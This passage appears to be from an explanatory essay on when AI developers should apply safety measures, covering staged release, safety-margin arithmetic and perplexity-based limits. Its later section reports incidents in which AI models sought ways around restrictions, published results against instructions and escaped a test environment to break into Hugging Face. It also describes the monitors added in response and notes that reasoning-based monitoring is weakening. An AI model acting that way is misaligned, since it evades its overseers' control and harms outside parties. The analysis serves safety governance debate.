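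The delay kept the full model from the public for almost nine months. During that time, researchers could not check OpenAI's claims about it directly, and some groups spent money training their own copies. The delay may also have held back useful products, since OpenAI had listed writing assistants, translation and speech recognition among the likely benefits. The smaller versions limited this loss. By July, for example, one company had built a tool on GPT-2 that suggests code to programmers. OpenAI said in May that it had weighed the demand for beneficial uses, but it published no estimate of the delay's downsides.

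The copies reduced both the benefit of the delay and its cost. If C is the cost of delay, H is the harm that might follow an immediate release, and s is the share of that harm that a delay would prevent, then delay is worthwhile when:

probability of harm > C ÷ (s × H)

In the earlier invented example, the harm from misuse was fifty times as bad as the harm from the delay, and waiting prevented all of the misuse, so the threshold was 2 percent. If half of the would-be abusers could use someone else's copy, s falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 4 percent. But if copies also served half of the legitimate users, the harm from the delay would halve and the threshold would return to 2 percent. The existence of copies therefore does not by itself show that withholding GPT-2 was pointless. Leaks can have the same effect as copying. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts that when Stability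 AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the model leaked 12 days after the company first offered access.

Brundage's larger worry was the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI's new account treated concerns as alarmist unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". By that standard, OpenAI would have published the full GPT-2 in February 2019, when it had no example of anyone misusing the model. If developers had to prove a model safe before releasing it, OpenAI could not have released the full version even in November, when it still could not rule out threats it didn't know about. In 2019 the company instead released a little more whenever the previous version seemed to have done no harm, and judged for itself when it had seen enough evidence.

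## When to apply safety measures

A developer that waits for proof of danger, as Brundage feared OpenAI would, may add its safeguards too late, but one that acts on every suspicion will hold back harmless systems. OpenAI tries to manage this problem through iterative deployment, its policy of using what it learns from each released system to make the next one safer. How well this works depends on the size of the steps between systems and on how far the current system is from a dangerous one.

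### The case for learning from each release

OpenAI argued for gradual release in a 2023 statement about its plans for AGI. It said that ideas that seem right in theory often work out strangely in practice, so it wanted to release less powerful systems first and avoid having only one chance to get things right. Millions of users will try far more than testers can think of, and each failure they find can become a test or a safeguard for the next model. Gradual release also gives governments time to write rules and people time to get used to the technology while mistakes still do fairly little harm.

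This works only if the next system resembles the current one closely enough for the lessons to carry over, and if people can recover from the current one's failures. OpenAI acknowledged some limits in its 2025 safety page, which calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. For systems too risky to release widely, it suggested testing them in secure settings, giving access only to trusted users, or releasing something the AI has made instead of the AI itself.

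In 2023 OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, but it didn't say what evidence would show such a shift. It expected the transition to AGI to be fast in its final stages even if it started slowly. Developers would then have the least time to learn from each system before the next one arrived, at the stage when those lessons mattered most. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called for few new rules for systems about as capable as that year's, but said the whole field might have to consider slowing down as it got closer to recursive self-improvement.

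### Small steps toward a dangerous level

MIRI, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded to study the dangers of advanced AI, published a detailed reply to OpenAI's 2025 page as part of a series whose authors speak only for themselves. *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that a change can be predictable without being safe. Alexander's imaginary AI, for example, always follows its trend but still transforms society in a single year.

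The author also thinks OpenAI contradicts itself. The company describes a gradual transition but expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The author takes this to mean centuries of change in a few years. OpenAI said only that the change would begin within a few years, so the contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Still, OpenAI ought to explain how fast it expects such a large change to happen.

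OpenAI hopes that capable AI will help to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. This requires an AI that is good enough to do the research but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. The MIRI author's most important objection is that nobody knows where these two levels of capability are, or whether there is a meaningful gap between them. If the dangerous level comes first, a developer could pass that level while still gathering the evidence it needs.

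The author would therefore put the burden of proof on the company, and rejects the idea that researchers can study future risks scientifically only by building more powerful systems. OpenAI's chief scientist offers some evidence for that idea in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), where he writes that progress on alignment has usually depended on progress in AI itself. Reasoning models, for instance, made it possible to look for bad intentions by reading a model's written reasoning. But he adds that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. What researchers learn from one generation of models can therefore stop being true of the next, which weakens the case for iterative deployment even when the steps are small.

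The steps between models may not be small. Trager, the Oxford governance researcher, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be so similar. The size of a step also depends on which ability one measures. Astra was six weeks ahead of the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index but probably several years ahead on tasks it had to do without written reasoning. Experience with the previous model would have prepared a safety team well for the advance on the index but badly for the advance on those tasks.

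Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, raised a different problem in the same article, which is that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone has found a way to contain them. Staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, partly addresses this because only a small group is exposed at first. It helps less when the harm doesn't depend on how many people have access, such as when a single user can cause it or the system acts outside its instructions during a test.

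### Waiting for evidence

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while good evidence about its risks takes a long time to collect. Governments that act early may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, harm may happen first, or there may be too little time left to prepare.

Applying safety measures early can delay a product, which keeps its benefits from people for longer and can reduce the developer's lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A careful company that loses its lead may also lose influence over how others behave, although companies have an obvious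 interest in making that argument.

Delay can itself be dangerous if defenders need the new system. Pachocki considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming extremely good at breaking into computers, and he thinks defenders now have a short period in which they can use the best models to repair important systems before attackers have anything comparable. He warns that developers must not use this as an excuse for recklessness. The argument seems stronger for giving defenders early access to a finished model than for training the next one, which may create new weaknesses to defend against.

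Early measures can also address the wrong danger. A safeguard designed for a chatbot that answers one question at a time may do little for a system that works alone for days. OpenAI found in 2026 that its tests had this problem. Developers who act early therefore have to expect to replace some of their safeguards.

### How far below the danger to act

If a developer decides that a certain level of ability is dangerous without new safeguards, it needs to start building them when a model reaches a lower level, called the trigger. If it waits until a model reaches the dangerous level, it will be too late. The distance between the two levels is its safety margin.

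Say the developer tests its best model every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, ability passes the trigger the day after a test. Three months go by before the next test reveals this, and six more before the safeguards are ready. If ability doubles at a steady rate, its growth over those nine months is:

growth = 2^(9 ÷ doubling time in months)

At a doubling time of four months, close to recent estimates for METR's time horizon, ability grows 4.8 times. At seven months, nearer the average since 2019, it grows 2.4 times. The developer also has to allow for error in the test. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.8 hours with a range up to 20.4, so the true figure could have been 4.25 times the estimate. The full calculation is:

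trigger = dangerous level ÷ (growth × possible measurement error)

The table uses an invented dangerous level of 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Trigger if the test is exact | Trigger if ability may be 4.25 times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 times | 16.4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 4 months | 4.8 times | 8.4 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 89 days | 8.4 times | 4.7 hours | 1.1 hours |

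If ability doubles every four months, the developer should start work on safeguards when its best model measures 2 hours, a twentieth of the dangerous level. GPT-5 had already passed that in August 2025. A trigger this low often means acting earlier than necessary. If the 2-hour estimate were exact and the developer started at once, ability would take about 17 months to reach 40 hours, and the safeguards would be ready 11 months early.

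More frequent testing reduces the margin only a little. With monthly tests, seven months pass instead of nine, and ability grows by a factor of 3.4 instead of 4.8. Preparing the safeguards in advance helps much more, because it leaves only the three months between tests, during which ability grows by a factor of 1.7. The developer could get the same result by promising to stop improving its models at the trigger until the safeguards are ready.

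Ability rises in steps, with each new model, rather than smoothly as the formula assumes. If a developer trains a model every six months and the doubling time is still four months, each will be about 2.8 times as able as the last. A model just below the trigger could be followed by one at nearly three times the trigger, which would use up much of the margin before the developer can react. This example quantifies Trager's objection. One remedy is to assess the risk before each large training run instead of on fixed dates.

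### A scale with no danger mark

The calculation also requires a dangerous level, and nobody has one that applies to AI in general. A 40-hour horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Dividing by 4.8 makes sense only on a scale where twice the number means twice as much of something, which isn't true of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Better prompts or tools can also take a finished model past the dangerous level without new training.

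OpenAI proposed another scale on 22 November 2026, when it published the training loss of its models since GPT-3.5. It measured the loss on a fixed set of its own computer code that it had kept out of training. OpenAI calls this quantity log-perplexity (lower is better). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists what Pachocki reported at different levels:

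| Log-perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | New abilities expected, but nobody knows which |

Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. Yudkowsky went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writing that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. The table is therefore a judgement made in hindsight. A developer can't use it to decide how far above 0.70 to set a trigger, because the next ability could be harmless or disastrous, and Pachocki admits that OpenAI may not be testing for it.

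OpenAI's loss also began to fall faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76, where OpenAI says a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. A developer that had used the earlier rate to work out how far loss could fall within its nine-month margin would have allowed for about a seventh of the actual fall.

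Part of this acceleration may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small. But the data also show that a major advance may not show up in loss at all. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although reasoning models appeared in the nearly three years between them. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits, and notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

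Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the limit he proposes. He would tie each limit to a concrete achievement, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. Developers would stop at an agreed point and continue when their methods had improved, so they would not need to know exactly where the danger lies, although they would still have to choose the stopping point.

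Losses are also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss on each token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally good models both have a total loss of 80 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses are 0.80 and 0.62. The second would appear to have passed 0.68, and the first would appear to be far from it. Measuring the loss per character on a shared dataset would remove this difference.

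Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to the right token whenever that token contains a Z, so its loss is infinite even if it is otherwise very capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. A limit could also leave companies with a stock of unused, better training methods. If someone stole those methods or the limit ended, progress could catch up very quickly.

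Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project still think the proposal would help, because temporary delays give people time and the companies could correct a flawed standard later. Their support doesn't depend on finding a dangerous level, because they think safety work is already so far behind that development should slow down now. Someone who disagrees about that would need more evidence before choosing a limit.

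### What developers did near their thresholds

Since 2023, some developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or stop. They have often had to decide what to do without knowing whether a model had reached a threshold.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. The threshold for these protections concerned help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. In effect, this lowers the threshold by the size of the measurement error. Because the protections were in place from the first day, an absence of harm can't easily show whether they were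 necessary.

OpenAI's framework for dangerous abilities has two levels, High and Critical. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first to reach High in cybersecurity. This too was a precaution, since OpenAI lacked definite evidence that the model was that capable. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse and harmful actions by the model itself, and isolated its internal work on Astra more strictly.

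The two designations were about seven months apart. A developer on the worked example's schedule would have needed nine months after the first to prepare for the second, so it would have been about two months late. The later designation suggests that waiting for certainty at the High level would have left less time to prepare for Critical. It doesn't prove that the February precaution was necessary, because the model designated later was much stronger.

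The third case is a failure that testing missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had tested the model and given a limited number of staff monitored access to it. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for ways around it. In one case, it published results outside the company against its instructions. In another, it combined steps that could each look acceptable into something OpenAI would not have approved.

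OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. When it published the account, limited access had been back for several weeks and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

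OpenAI considers this a success for iterative deployment, and to a large extent it was. A small group found problems that the tests had missed, and OpenAI fixed them before giving more people access. But the case supports limited and monitored use more than public release. It also shows that some actions are hard to reverse. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results the model had published, but outsiders had already seen them and went on to use them. This did not matter because the results were harmless, but Chaudhry's objection would fully apply if a model released something dangerous.

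According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI announced the next day that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". The agents had escaped from an isolated test environment, so the harm came from a test, the stage at which developers are supposed to discover such dangers safely. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring, and restarted a large run on 28 August under stricter requirements.

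In September one of OpenAI's internal models again gained internet access without permission. The company paused work on its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

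OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse than Astra in safety tests. KTVU adds that researchers had raised concerns and that OpenAI had to weigh the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI acted on a comparison with the previous model, without having to show that the new one had crossed a fixed threshold. Such a comparison is useful when nobody knows where the danger begins, though it would not detect a danger that both models shared. Outsiders can't judge the decision well because the public never got the model. OpenAI later said that the September pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

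### Promises to stop and actual delays

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its thresholds, and dropped a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The reason for such a condition is that a company that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. But the old promise also reduced the safety margin needed. In the earlier example, a developer that will stop at the trigger has to allow only for the growth between tests, a factor of 1.7, while one that may continue also has to allow for growth during the building time, which raises the factor to 4.8.

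By September the leaders of both companies were asking for slower progress. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted governments, auditors or international bodies to enforce shared safety standards. Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. KTVU reports that he suggested mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and evaluators working inside AI companies.

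On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had decided to require better alignment and security before it trained its next generation of models. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no safety incident prompted the delay. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to security and safety work, with more than 100 other staff to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

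In the same essay, Amodei proposes applying safety measures earlier than most companies do now. He wants a law that requires developers to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before release. The incidents of 2026 support this. OpenAI's long-horizon model caused problems during internal use, and the attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so a review just before release would have come too late for either.

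Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Tech Trenches reports that he wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

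Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. The arithmetic supports him. If a new generation takes four months, a 14-day wait lengthens that by at most 12 percent, and probably by less because staff can keep using the previous model. Over the six further generations that Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waits total 12 weeks. The rule may be most useful as practice for a longer wait.

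Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough. The announcement is somewhat more credible because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a prospectus filed in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

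On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before they cross each successive threshold. According to Business Standard, OpenAI also wanted common standards so that companies that take longer to secure their systems don't fall behind those that hurry. Such standards would address the competition that led Anthropic to weaken its promise in February, but only among companies that accept them.

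Chinese developers might not slow down if American companies did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If they kept up their present pace, a six-week delay at every American company would shrink the American lead by about a fifth. ChinaTalk expects a smaller loss because Chinese companies would have less to learn from. It thinks that holding back releases would probably preserve the real gap, while restricting the computing power or methods that American developers use would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.
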